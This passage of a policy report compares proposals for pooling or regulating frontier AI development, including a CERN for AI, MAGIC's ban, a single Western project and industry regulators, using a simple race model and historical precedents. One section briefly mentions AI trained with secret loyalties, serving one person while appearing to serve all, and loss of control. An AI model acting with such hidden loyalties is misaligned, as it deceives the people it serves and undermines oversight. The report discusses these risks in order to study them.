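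The treaty also bars CERN from military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. Both rules would be awkward for an AI laboratory. Publishing a model that can break into computer networks could do harm, unlike publishing findings about the Higgs boson.

CERN's members contribute about 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year, or roughly $1.5 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that OpenAI expected to burn about $9 billion that year on sales of $13 billion. That implies spending of about $22 billion, nearly fifteen times what CERN's members contribute. The $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised in November 2026 would cover those contributions for more than fifty years. An AI laboratory with CERN's budget could do useful research, but it could not keep up with the leading AI companies.

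A CERN for AI could at least start faster than CERN's main accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, which took more than 10,000 scientists and engineers over a decade to build. Chatham House points out that a data centre consists of many identical chips and servers, so a laboratory could add them in stages.

### What a safety institute could do

A shared computing facility would do little about the race, because its users would mostly be universities and small companies far behind the leaders. A safety institute could do more, even without building frontier models.

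The institute could produce benchmarks and auditing tools that everyone needs but no company has much reason to pay for. It might also persuade several companies to give it access to their models, so its researchers could compare them. Academics who dislike commercial work would have another place to do research.

But Chatham House expects such an institute to depend on the companies for information about the most capable systems, and to get it late unless the law requires disclosure. It also warns that the institute could draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can see what their colleagues are building. And if the institute needed its own copies of models to test them, there would be another place the models could be stolen from.

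The race model shows how much success would help. In the basic version, each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit. If it reduces capability by k units instead, a laggard has to cut its safety to a level lead / k below the leader's to catch up. By the same reasoning as before, the leader can then choose a safety level of lead / (k × e). With a lead of 0.05 and an enmity (e) of 0.5, that is 0.1 when k is 1 and 0.2 when k is 0.5. Halving the capability lost to precautions therefore raises the leader's safety as much as doubling the lead, and no company or country has to give up anything. However, the methods have to work on the newest models, which the institute would see last.

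### Brundage's pooled project

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI until 2024, uses the term in the third sense. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley and a vision for a "CERN for AI"*, he defines it as many countries and companies pooling their resources in a single civilian project, possibly spread over several sites, to develop AI "securely, safely, and in the global interest." Over time, the project would become the world's leading developer.

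He admits that this definition leaves most of the design open:

- what the project is for, and which countries take part
- what companies and countries get in return for joining
- whether it is a government agency, a nonprofit or something else
- who makes large and small decisions
- whether it starts from scratch or builds on existing companies
- whether those companies carry on developing AI alongside it
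- what order the steps come in, and who earns money from the results

The project's effect on the race depends most on whether the companies keep developing advanced AI. If they do, the project is one more competitor until it gets well ahead of them.

Brundage prefers a small coalition that grows gradually and works on security and safety before pooling its research on capabilities, because otherwise thieves could steal the combined results. He favors pooling partly because the best security engineer and the best safety researcher can currently help only one company each, and it may not be the one with the most dangerous model. He also argues that a project with a very large lead could take its time, because a small rival couldn't win even if it ignored safety completely.

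In the basic race model, that requires a lead of 1, the amount a team gives up by being completely safe. Today's leading developers are close to each other, so the project would need to include nearly all of them to approach that lead. Brundage acknowledges that pooling their computing power and secrets would also speed up AI, but he thinks even a fairly reckless version of the project might be safer than companies scaling up separately.

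One danger is that whoever controlled the project would have enormous power. Brundage answers that building AI in one place doesn't require giving control to one group. Governments and the public could help set the rules for the AI's behaviour, and the riskiest decisions could need approval from many parties. But he also notes that a country with a secret AI project could keep voting for caution at the shared laboratory while its own researchers caught up. He suggests leaving some decisions to randomly selected people, who would have no rival project to protect.

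Brundage is least sure about military AI. If the laboratory did only civilian work, the Pentagon and the Chinese army might keep their own frontier projects. If it did military work too, many countries would hesitate to join, and it would have little in common with CERN.

### Where the recent initiatives fit

When European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced the EU's gigafactories in February 2025, she called them a public-private partnership "akin to a CERN for AI." Companies could train large models in these shared facilities, but the EU would not build a model itself. That November the Commission also started a €107 million pilot called RAISE, which gives scientists computing power, data and funding.

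*Building CERN for AI* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposed something closer to Brundage's idea. Its laboratory would develop general-purpose AI and cost roughly €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, or about $12 billion to $14 billion a year. That is a little over half of what OpenAI spent in 2025, so the laboratory might have got near the frontier that year, but costs have risen a good deal since.

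Telecompaper describes Europe's new joint laboratory, EFAI, as a place to work on frontier models, but the plans in the Élysée announcement are closer to those of a well-funded research institute. EFAI would probably affect the race only if it discovered a better way to build AI.

A group that includes the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year*. At the start of 2026, 15% would have been more than two million H100 equivalents, over twice what OpenAI's full Abilene campus would hold. That much capacity would be enough for a frontier project if Europe concentrated it, but a capacity target doesn't determine who uses the chips.

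The Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science sounds more ambitious than any of these because it calls ordinary AI "super intelligence." It calls for using AI to speed up science, and the United States and 16 other countries, including Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea, endorsed it on 4 October 2026. *Trump Addresses United Nations* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Trump told the United Nations in September that official American documents would now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence."

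IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) reports that the countries agreed to try new ways of funding and organising research, give researchers more access to AI tools, data and computing power, and support young scientists. They did not announce a joint laboratory. According to Rønning's *Vitenskapsakademiet ber Norge stå opp mot omstridt Trump-initiativ* (2026), the declaration fits on one page, and the controversy it caused in Germany and Norway was about academic freedom and universities losing research money, not racing.

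| Initiative | Closest meaning of "CERN for AI" | Would it build frontier models? | Likely effect on racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | Shared facility | No, but its users might | Small, unless they help a company catch up |
| RAISE | Shared facility | No | Almost none |
| Centre for Future Generations' laboratory | Pooled project | Yes, if funding kept up with costs | One more competitor |
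| EFAI | Research institute | Apparently not | Small, unless it finds a cheaper method |
| Kyoto Vision | Shared access to AI tools, with no facility of its own | No | Almost none |

None of the five would require a single company to slow down.

### MAGIC: one laboratory and a ban

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban everyone else from training models with more than a set amount of computing power. Companies could keep making narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud.

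**Membership.** The United States and China might lead the project with a first group of supporters, but every country could join. Hausenloy and colleagues want membership to be as wide as possible because the ban works better with more members. They would admit far fewer people to the most sensitive research, choosing them for expertise and security while trying to represent many countries. A small state would therefore join mainly for safety and a share of the benefits.

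**Research.** MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as those that already existed, and try to make them easier to understand and to prove them safe. It would move to more capable models only if it succeeded, and otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. Nobody knows how to prove that a model like Claude or GPT is safe, so on a strict reading MAGIC might never get past its first step, which some supporters of the ban would be happy with.

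**Security.** The laboratory would be in a neutral country and cut off from the internet. Staff would know only their own part of the work, accept monitoring of their private lives, and risk prison for leaking secrets. Non-compete clauses would stop them from doing similar work after they left. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that a huge organisation can keep secrets, but Klaus Fuchs and other spies inside it gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. MAGIC would have the harder task of keeping secrets from governments whose own citizens worked there.

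**Sharing the benefits.** The first products would be scientific results, perhaps new medicines, from narrow AI systems. These cost little to share once they exist, so all members could have them. If MAGIC later built general-purpose AI that was safe enough to use, members would also divide the economic gains fairly. Hausenloy and colleagues don't give a formula, so "fairly" could mean equal shares per country, per person or per dollar contributed.

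**Enforcement.** Cloud companies, which already track how much computing their customers use, would have to refuse any training run above the limit. Governments would check on each other and keep a directory of advanced chips. Countries that stayed out or cheated would lose access to the chips, their designs and the machines that make them. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether governments would agree to this. They imagine the United States and a few other countries first passing national bans, then turning them into a treaty.

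They compare this to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so it's a good precedent for that part of the proposal. But chemical companies could sell substitutes for the banned products, whereas an AI company has no substitute to offer customers who want the most capable general model.

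Members would also have to keep lowering the computing limit. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by researchers working with Epoch AI, estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, members would have to lower the limit by almost two-thirds each year to keep the same capabilities out of reach. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to drop to about 5.5 × 10²³ after five years, which is less than twice what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Many more organisations could afford a run of that size, so inspectors would have to watch many more places.

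### Why the ban does most of the work

Even without the laboratory, the ban would end the race between developers for as long as it held, because nobody could lawfully train a more advanced model. The companies would carry on as before if governments built the laboratory but did not adopt the ban.

The race model leads to the same conclusion. In the earlier example, a leading company at 1.0 and a rival at 0.95, with an enmity of 0.5, produce a safety level of 0.1. Adding an international laboratory at 0.7 doesn't change this. If a ban holds every outsider to 0.6 while the laboratory reaches 1.0, the lead is 0.4 and the laboratory can choose a safety level of 0.8. If sharing the benefits also reduces the outsiders' enmity to 0.4, the laboratory can take every precaution. But if a secret project reaches 0.95 and the laboratory finds out, the safety level falls back to about 0.1.

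So the laboratory's lead depends on how well the ban is enforced. The laboratory in turn helps keep the ban in place, because countries may find it easier to give up their own projects if they expect to benefit from a shared one. It also gives researchers a legal place to work on the safety problems that would have to be solved before anyone lifted the ban.

Later proposals changed how the joint laboratory and the ban work. In *A Narrow Path* (2024), which Miotti co-wrote for the campaign group ControlAI, one body sets and enforces the limits and a separate laboratory does the research. This is an improvement because a laboratory that polices its competitors has a conflict of interest. Forethought's Intelsat for AGI keeps the joint developer but weakens the ban by letting outside projects train very large models with permission.

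In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, drafted a treaty that includes no joint laboratory. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the level at which Forethought would require permission, and require countries to register even fairly small groups of chips. It would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, whereas MAGIC would respond to such methods only by lowering its limit on training runs. The treaty would be better at preventing a secret race, but governments would have to supervise what researchers study.

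### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent for MAGIC is a failed plan to control nuclear technology. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, proposed to the United Nations that an International Atomic Development Authority should own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with the uranium mines. The authority would license and inspect less dangerous activities, and would do its own research so that it knew more about nuclear technology than any country that might try to cheat.

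The United States offered to stop making atomic bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over its knowledge, but only after the system of control was working. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and no great power could veto it in the UN Security Council.

The UN's atomic energy commission approved a version of the plan at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the episode for its lessons about AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). They found that radical plans like this one can attract support even from hard-headed officials, though some of that support was cynical.

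The Soviet government had several reasons to refuse, and they apply unevenly to China and the United States today.

**Who would disarm first?** The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up control of its uranium while America still had the bomb. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that countries destroy their bombs first and agree on controls afterwards. With AI, the United States and China could stop large training runs on the same day. But a freeze would preserve the American lead, and most of the laboratory's experts would probably come from American companies. China might demand an end to restrictions on chip exports before it let inspectors in, while the United States would want inspectors in before it lifted them.

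**Who would have the votes?** The United States could count on a friendly majority at the UN in 1946, so the Soviet Union thought an authority without a veto would be under American control. China could raise the same objection to a laboratory made up mostly of American allies. But the United States couldn't be sure of a majority today in an organisation open to every country, so it would probably want a veto too. If both countries had one, each could block MAGIC from punishing it, and they are the two members most able to break the ban.

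Stalin did not want foreigners inspecting Soviet industry, let alone owning part of it. MAGIC would be less intrusive in one respect, because it wouldn't have to own the chip factories. But its inspectors would have to know what the chips were being used for, which could expose company secrets and military work. American companies might resist that as strongly as the Chinese government would.

**Did the other side want its own?** In August 1945 Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb, and his scientists tested one four years later. He might well have refused any plan that stopped them. China's position is less clear. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes President Xi Jinping's call for "international consensus" to guide AI. It also celebrates Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters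 that anyone can download. Beijing could support a good deal of international governance and still reject a treaty that stopped its companies from building the next version. Washington is no keener on such a treaty, since Bessent has ruled out even a national pause for fear that China would get ahead.

The situation today is more hopeful than in 1946 in one way. Stalin had no reason to fear that a Soviet bomb would escape his control, whereas an advanced AI could be as dangerous to the country that built it as to its rivals. A government that believed this would want to restrain its own developers even if it didn't trust the other side. But it would still need to be convinced that the other government shared this belief, and neither government has yet offered to put its own companies under an international ban.

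## Which designs would reduce racing, and what they would cost

MAGIC's ban would reduce racing the most of the seven designs if governments could enforce it, but it also seems to be the one they are least likely to accept. The table compares all seven by their effect on the three quantities in the race model, assuming that each works roughly as its supporters intend, which is optimistic for most of them.

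| Design | Number of developers | Enmity | Lead | Who remains outside | Who has final control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's stop-and-assist promise | One fewer, if OpenAI ever stops | Very low towards the project it helps | Grows to the distance from the next rival | Every other developer | OpenAI's directors, then the other company's |
| Open Global Investment | Same | A little lower in small countries, hardly lower in great powers | Same, or larger if new shares pay for growth | States that can't or won't buy | Company managers and the host government |
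| Sanders's fund | Same | Could halve between American companies, but the bill forbids coordination | Shrinks over China | Chinese developers | The fund's commission, through half the votes |
| US government project | American developers become one | Gone at home, probably higher in China | Grows if China responds weakly | China and America's allies | The president |
| Intelsat for AGI | Members' frontier developers become one | Lower among members | Grows if members pay for larger training runs | China, at least at first | The United States, with allied vetoes on major decisions |
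| Bridge powers' developer | One more | Depends on why members join | Shrinks if the project succeeds | The United States and China | Member states, under voting rules nobody has written |
| MAGIC | One | Lower if members share the benefits | Very large while the ban holds | Countries that refuse to sign | Member states, under voting rules nobody has written |

Sanders's fund would shrink America's lead over China because the tax makes capital more expensive for every American developer but not for Chinese ones. The gaps between the American companies might not change.

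Owners often lack final control, meaning the power to start or stop a training run. Shareholders in Open Global Investment would not have that power. In its overview of Intelsat for AGI, Forethought describes a design in which the United States makes day-to-day decisions and other countries influence a few. An ally could therefore help block the choice of contractor but would have little say over how fast the contractor worked.

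The designs that would reduce racing the most also tend to concentrate power the most. The main dispute about merging developers is whether less racing is worth that concentration of power.

### Should there be only one Western project?

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson find it very unclear whether merging the Western AGI projects into one would be good or bad. They tentatively guess that it would be bad on balance, because it would concentrate power.

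They accept that a merger would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside a single project can race each other, and governments could instead limit racing by regulating separate companies. Competition also gives companies some incentive to scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research, an incentive a monopoly would lack.

**A Western merger could either ease or intensify the race with China.** Pooling the West's chips might speed up its work and lengthen its lead, which would let it go slowly later. But a large government project would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas, and China might respond by merging its own developers or trying to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Hadshar and Davidson guess that the race between the two countries would intensify. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an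 AI Race* says that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If that is right, a Western merger could provoke China to start.

**The effect on security is also uncertain.** A single merged project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would also be a more valuable target. Suppose Chinese spies have a 20% chance of stealing the weights from each of three companies, independently. They would then have a 49% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8³). A merged project would be safer if spies had less than a 49% chance of stealing its weights, but they would put much more effort into that one target.

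Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China. Better defences would keep out criminals and small states, but China has the skill to get past them and would have a stronger motive to steal after a merger. They also see no reason in principle why the US government couldn't protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves.

**A single project would make power more concentrated.** No other Western developer would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its wrongdoing. That matters especially for secret loyalties, where an AI is trained to serve a particular person while appearing to serve everybody. A monopoly would also have less reason to sell its best models, so the rest of the world would fall further behind. A single project would probably also work more closely with the White House than any of five companies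 could, because there is only one president.

A careful design could reduce these dangers. The project might do only the basic training and safety testing, then share slightly weaker models with many companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Rules could also bar it from lobbying or investing in the media. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that this is enough, because a monopoly, unlike a company with competitors, would not have to sell its models to survive. It would share them only because of a policy, which it could abandon once it was powerful enough.

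Involving more governments is another possible safeguard. *AGI and World Government*, published by Forethought, considers what should happen if the first AGI project might become powerful enough to be a de facto world government. Forethought prefers a project run by several democracies to one run by a company or a single government. Its simplified model gives each democratic leader a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses. If four leaders would have to conspire to turn the project into an autocracy, the chance that all four have such impulses is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

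That figure is too low because the leaders' choices are not independent. Authoritarian politics can spread between countries, and one leader can bribe or threaten another. If each of the other three leaders had a 50% chance of going along once the first had tried it, the risk would be 0.2 × 0.5³, or 2.5%, about fifteen times higher. The number of votes in the treaty may also matter less than the number of people whose help a leader would need to seize the computers.

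Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compare these dangers more broadly. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate a US national project against light regulation of private companies, which is close to the present situation:

| Danger | US national project | Light regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Losing control of AI | High | High |
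| Misuse by terrorists and others | Low | High |
| War between great powers | High | Medium |
| Lasting authoritarian rule or similar | High | Medium |

By these ratings, a national project lowers the risk of misuse but raises the risks of war and tyranny, and has no clear effect on the risk of loss of control. The ratings are judgements, and Barnett and Scher prefer a worldwide halt to either option.

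The best case for merging rests on a higher risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI than Hadshar and Davidson's estimate of below 10%. Suppose a merger would cut that risk by a quarter but add 3 percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the original risk is 8%, the merger removes 2 points of risk and isn't worth it, but if the original risk is 20%, it removes 5 points and is. Someone with Evan Hubinger's estimate, above 10% within a decade, could accept most of Hadshar and Davidson's reasoning and reach the opposite conclusion.

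Separate projects also give humanity more chances to make a fatal mistake. If five projects each had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 23%. The true figure would be lower, since companies use similar methods and would probably succeed or fail together, but it would still be higher than the risk from one equally careful project.

Finally, Hadshar and Davidson thought it "pretty feasible" to regulate the worst effects of racing between Western companies. Two years later, Washington still relies on voluntary testing and a non-binding accord. They acknowledge that their conclusion could be wrong if regulation is very unlikely to work. Their assumption that regulation is feasible is probably the weakest part of their case today, although that weakness is as much an argument for better regulation as for a merger.

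Some supporters of a merger say it will happen anyway, because training will become too expensive for more than one developer. Hadshar and Davidson reply that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can share the market and both make money. They add that antitrust law discourages monopolies.

### Would a developer with a lead slow down?

In the race model, a leader takes all the precautions its lead allows, but a real leader might use the lead to go faster. Hadshar and Davidson warn that a government that merged its developers to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, even with a larger lead.

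This matters most for Forethought's Intelsat design, which would pay for training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation used in the largest runs grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a run three times larger would come eight to ten months early, and one ten times larger about a year and a half early.

Suppose a Western project would reach the dangerous stage in 24 months and China would reach it in 30. If larger training runs get the project there in 16 months and China doesn't react, the project can wait 14 months before China catches up, instead of 6. China still reaches that stage in month 30, so the project gains eight months with the dangerous model but loses eight months of preparation with weaker ones.

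That can be a good trade, because researchers learn more about a dangerous model once they can study it. Hadshar and Davidson also think safety work is particularly valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence. Suppose a month of safety work at that stage is worth two months beforehand, and the project will use its lead to pause with probability q.

- If China doesn't react, the project loses 8 months of early work and gains 8 months of possible pause, worth 16q. The trade pays if q is above 50%.
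- If China speeds up by three months, the possible pause grows by only 5 months, worth 10q. The trade pays if q is above 80%.
- If China speeds up by four months or more, it never pays.

Theft of the weights would be even worse, because it could eliminate the whole lead at once. So the trade works only if the rival is slow to respond and the project's leaders are very likely to stop when they said they would. A treaty could make stopping more likely by requiring the project to halt at a set level of capability unless two-thirds of members voted to continue. A government that wanted to continue would then have to win that vote, instead of only having to block a vote to stop.

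Keeping a large lead also conflicts with limiting the leader's power. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a government could require the leading developer to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation used for its best one. (Effective computation also counts improvements in algorithms.) This would stop the leader from getting too far ahead for rivals to catch up. But it would limit how long the leader could pause, because rivals would start only a factor of ten behind.

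### What public projects have done when they had rivals

The Human Genome Project is the clearest case of a public project that suddenly gained a private competitor. It began in 1990, led by two US government agencies with partners in several other countries, and planned to read all human DNA by 2005 for about $3 billion. In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter announced a company, soon named Celera, that would do it by 2001 for about $300 million.

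Within days, the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, responded by roughly doubling its funding for the public project's main British laboratory. That autumn the project's American leaders brought the final deadline forward to 2003 and promised a rough draft by the end of 2001. In March 1999 they moved the draft's deadline to the spring of 2000.

The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House on 26 June 2000, after a Department of Energy official brokered a truce. The public draft still had about 150,000 gaps. The public project finished in April 2003, two years ahead of the original schedule, with fewer than 400 gaps and at a cost of $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. That total also covered maps, new technology and the genomes of other species, so it is not comparable with Celera's budget. The National Human Genome Research Institute estimated that the public draft alone cost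 about $300 million worldwide.

The Human Genome Project had no shareholders, yet it began racing almost as soon as it had a competitor, and it accepted a rougher first result to go faster. This did little harm because scientists could fill the gaps later, but an AI developer that skipped precautions might not be able to fix the consequences. The public laboratories also published their data every day, and Celera, their private competitor, combined that data with its own while restricting access to its results. An international AI laboratory that published everything would help its rivals in the same way.

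The Manhattan Project is a more discouraging example, because it continued after it no longer had a rival. It cost about $2 billion at the time, and many of its scientists had joined because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. In November 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to building one. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos soon afterwards, the only scientist known to have done so on grounds of conscience. The others kept working after Germany surrendered, and they tested the bomb in July 1945. The war with Japan gave the government another reason to continue, but the change shows how easily one purpose for a project can replace another.

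Apollo, which cost about $25 billion, is evidence that a project in a race can pause for safety but may still take serious risks to win. After a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967, NASA flew no crews for 20 months, although it was racing the Soviet Union and had promised a landing by the end of the decade. Then in December 1968 it sent three men around the moon on a rocket that had never carried people and had suffered engine failures on its previous flight. At the time, the lunar lander was late and the CIA thought the Soviets might get there first.

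Government projects can evidently stop after an obvious disaster, but none of these cases shows a project using a comfortable lead to prevent one, which is what supporters of a single AI project need it to do.

### Can regulation do the same without changing who owns the companies?

The rules that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI proposed in the summer of 2026 would leave their companies separate and privately owned.

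In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. Developers would have to let outsiders test any model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release.

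In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis prefers a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers with industry funding and federal supervision. Developers would at first voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Hassabis told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that most of the body's board should be independent and that he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

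Altman made his proposal in the Financial Times on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he wants an American-led forum that would set standards and give countries and companies that follow them access to the technology. Altman wrote that the forum could guard against commercial pressures that lead to "unsafe racing," but he left open how it would enforce its rules.

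| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the rules become compulsory | At once | After a voluntary period | When a country or company wants access |
| Power over releases | Government can block or reverse them | Can keep a model out of the US market, once compulsory | Unclear |
| Power over development | None at this stage | Could coordinate a slowdown | Unclear |
| Reach | United States, coordinated with other democracies | Any frontier model sold in the United States | International |

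OpenAI's June plan was milder than Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urges governments to accept the companies' offer of common standards, but to involve civil society and make the resulting standards binding.

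The race model shows why a common rule could work. If regulators set a minimum safety level for everyone, the laggard can't go below it, so the leader stays ahead at any safety level up to the minimum plus its lead. In the earlier example, an American rival at 0.95 limits the leader, at 1.0, to a safety level of 0.1. With a minimum of 0.5, the leader can choose 0.55 with the same owners and the same lead of 0.05.

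But an American rule doesn't bind China, which had a capability of 0.8 and an enmity of 1 in that example. If the rule makes the American leader keep its safety at 0.5, the leader's score is 0.5, and China can win with a safety level just below 0.3. The highest minimum that doesn't let China win is about 0.2. On these numbers, that minimum would double the leader's safety from 0.1 to 0.2, the same improvement as merging the two American companies, but without concentrating power.

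The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, also makes this objection. He argues in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) that Amodei's agency would handicap the United States because China would not adopt the same constraints. He called the agency "a DMV for AI," after the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues.

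Hassabis's rules would cover Chinese models too, which would protect American companies from less careful competitors in their home market but wouldn't stop China from building a more powerful model for itself. Amodei would also have democracies share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. If that held China's capability at 0.6, the safe minimum in the example would rise to 0.4. But tight controls would give Beijing another reason to think the West was trying to hold China back.

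All this assumes that regulators can measure safety and check it throughout development. The three proposals concentrate on what happens just before a release, so they would remove some race incentives and leave others.

If every company had to take the same tests, none could gain by skipping them to launch before a competitor, and investors would have little reason to punish a company for the delay. The tests would make companies more careful before launch. But if every model had to wait 30 days, each company would still want to start its 30 days first, because it would gain as much as before from finishing early.

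Companies could also keep racing with models they use only for their own research. Amodei would test for automated research, but he describes a power over deployment, which may not cover internal use. Hassabis's coordinated slowdown could cover it, though he doesn't explain who would order one or what would happen to a company that refused. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a more direct rule, under which training any significantly more capable AI would need a central body's approval.

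Rules also do not reduce enmity. An investor in Anthropic still loses if OpenAI wins, and staff still want to be first. Companies would keep competing for chips, capital and researchers, and would have a strong incentive to persuade the regulator to accept a lower standard. Shared ownership addresses these incentives, so it could be useful alongside regulation.

Axios reports another worry, regulatory capture, in which rules meant to make AI safer end up protecting the largest companies. These companies have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated process, while start-ups and open-source developers may not. Having fewer new competitors might reduce racing, but it would also make the public more dependent on companies that helped write their own rules.

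The U.S. government came close to trying a version of Hassabis's plan. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, cite a July Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, which Bessent had helped to develop. The draft executive order then did not win enough support within the administration. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to set up their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

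*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a body that would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has specified its enforcement powers. FINRA can punish brokers effectively because American law requires most brokerages that deal with the public to belong to it, so expulsion puts them out of business. An AI company that disliked the new authority's decision could leave. If the authority did coordinate a slowdown, its members could face antitrust suits without the federal supervision that helps protect FINRA from such suits.

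## Paying owners, raising capital and keeping staff

A voluntary standards body would leave shareholders with everything they own now, but the designs that would reduce racing the most would not. A government that merged or took over AI developers would have to pay their owners or find a lawful way to avoid paying them. It would also have to fund the computing that private investors pay for today and persuade staff to stay.

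### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation." Courts usually set compensation at market value on the day of the taking, so an owner who believes their company will be worth ten times as much in five years gets nothing extra for that belief.

Whether the government owes owners anything depends on how it acts. During the Second World War, it took over coal mines in 1943 to prevent a strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) the Supreme Court made it cover one mine's losses under government control. The government had also ordered gold mines to close so that the miners would dig more useful metals. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Court awarded the gold companies nothing because the government had never taken possession of their mines.

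An order to stop training frontier models would look more like the gold case. For most regulations, courts follow *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978) and weigh the owner's loss, the expectations behind the investment and the character of the government's action. AI companies could argue that a permanent ban destroys most of their value. But their leaders have spent 2026 asking for regulation, so the companies would struggle to claim they never expected any.

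A tax paid in shares is harder to classify. Courts don't treat ordinary taxes as takings, even when they are high. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had taken property when it required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop. Sanders's bill calls its claim on half of each company a tax, but the companies would pay it in shares, which is somewhat like handing over part of a crop. Sanders could reply that the companies would issue new shares, so nobody would hand over an existing one. If a court considered it a tax on property, Congress might also have to divide it among the states by population, which would be unworkable.

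Foreign shareholders can make the same claims in American courts, and a few could also use investment treaties. These treaties typically let a government expropriate foreign investors only for a public purpose, without discrimination, and with prompt payment of the full market value. An investor who thinks the government has not met these conditions can take it to international arbitration.

Most big foreign investors in AI come from countries without such a treaty, including Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Japan. Singapore has one, so its fund GIC could probably bring a claim over its 1% of Anthropic. A 1953 treaty promises Japanese investors just compensation, but only their government could take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. SoftBank, which put $30 billion into OpenAI in February according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), would need the Japanese government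 to take up its case.

Recent American investment treaties also exempt measures that a government itself considers essential to its security, and a government that took over AI companies would surely consider the takeover essential. The United States has apparently never lost an arbitration under an investment treaty. These treaties therefore add little to the protection owners already have under the Fifth Amendment, and Bostrom's plan would need much stronger promises than the existing ones.

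### What OpenAI and Anthropic would cost

OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion on the stock market in early December (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). For comparison, the United States spent roughly $900 billion on defence in 2025.

| | All of it | Half of it | Years of defence spending to buy all of it |
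|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | $625 billion | 1.4 |
| Anthropic | $1.4 trillion | $700 billion | 1.6 |
| Both | $2.65 trillion | $1.325 trillion | 2.9 |

If the Treasury borrowed the whole $2.65 trillion at 4.5%, the interest would be about $120 billion a year. Buyers of listed companies also usually pay well above the market price to persuade shareholders to sell, though a compulsory purchase would avoid this extra cost.

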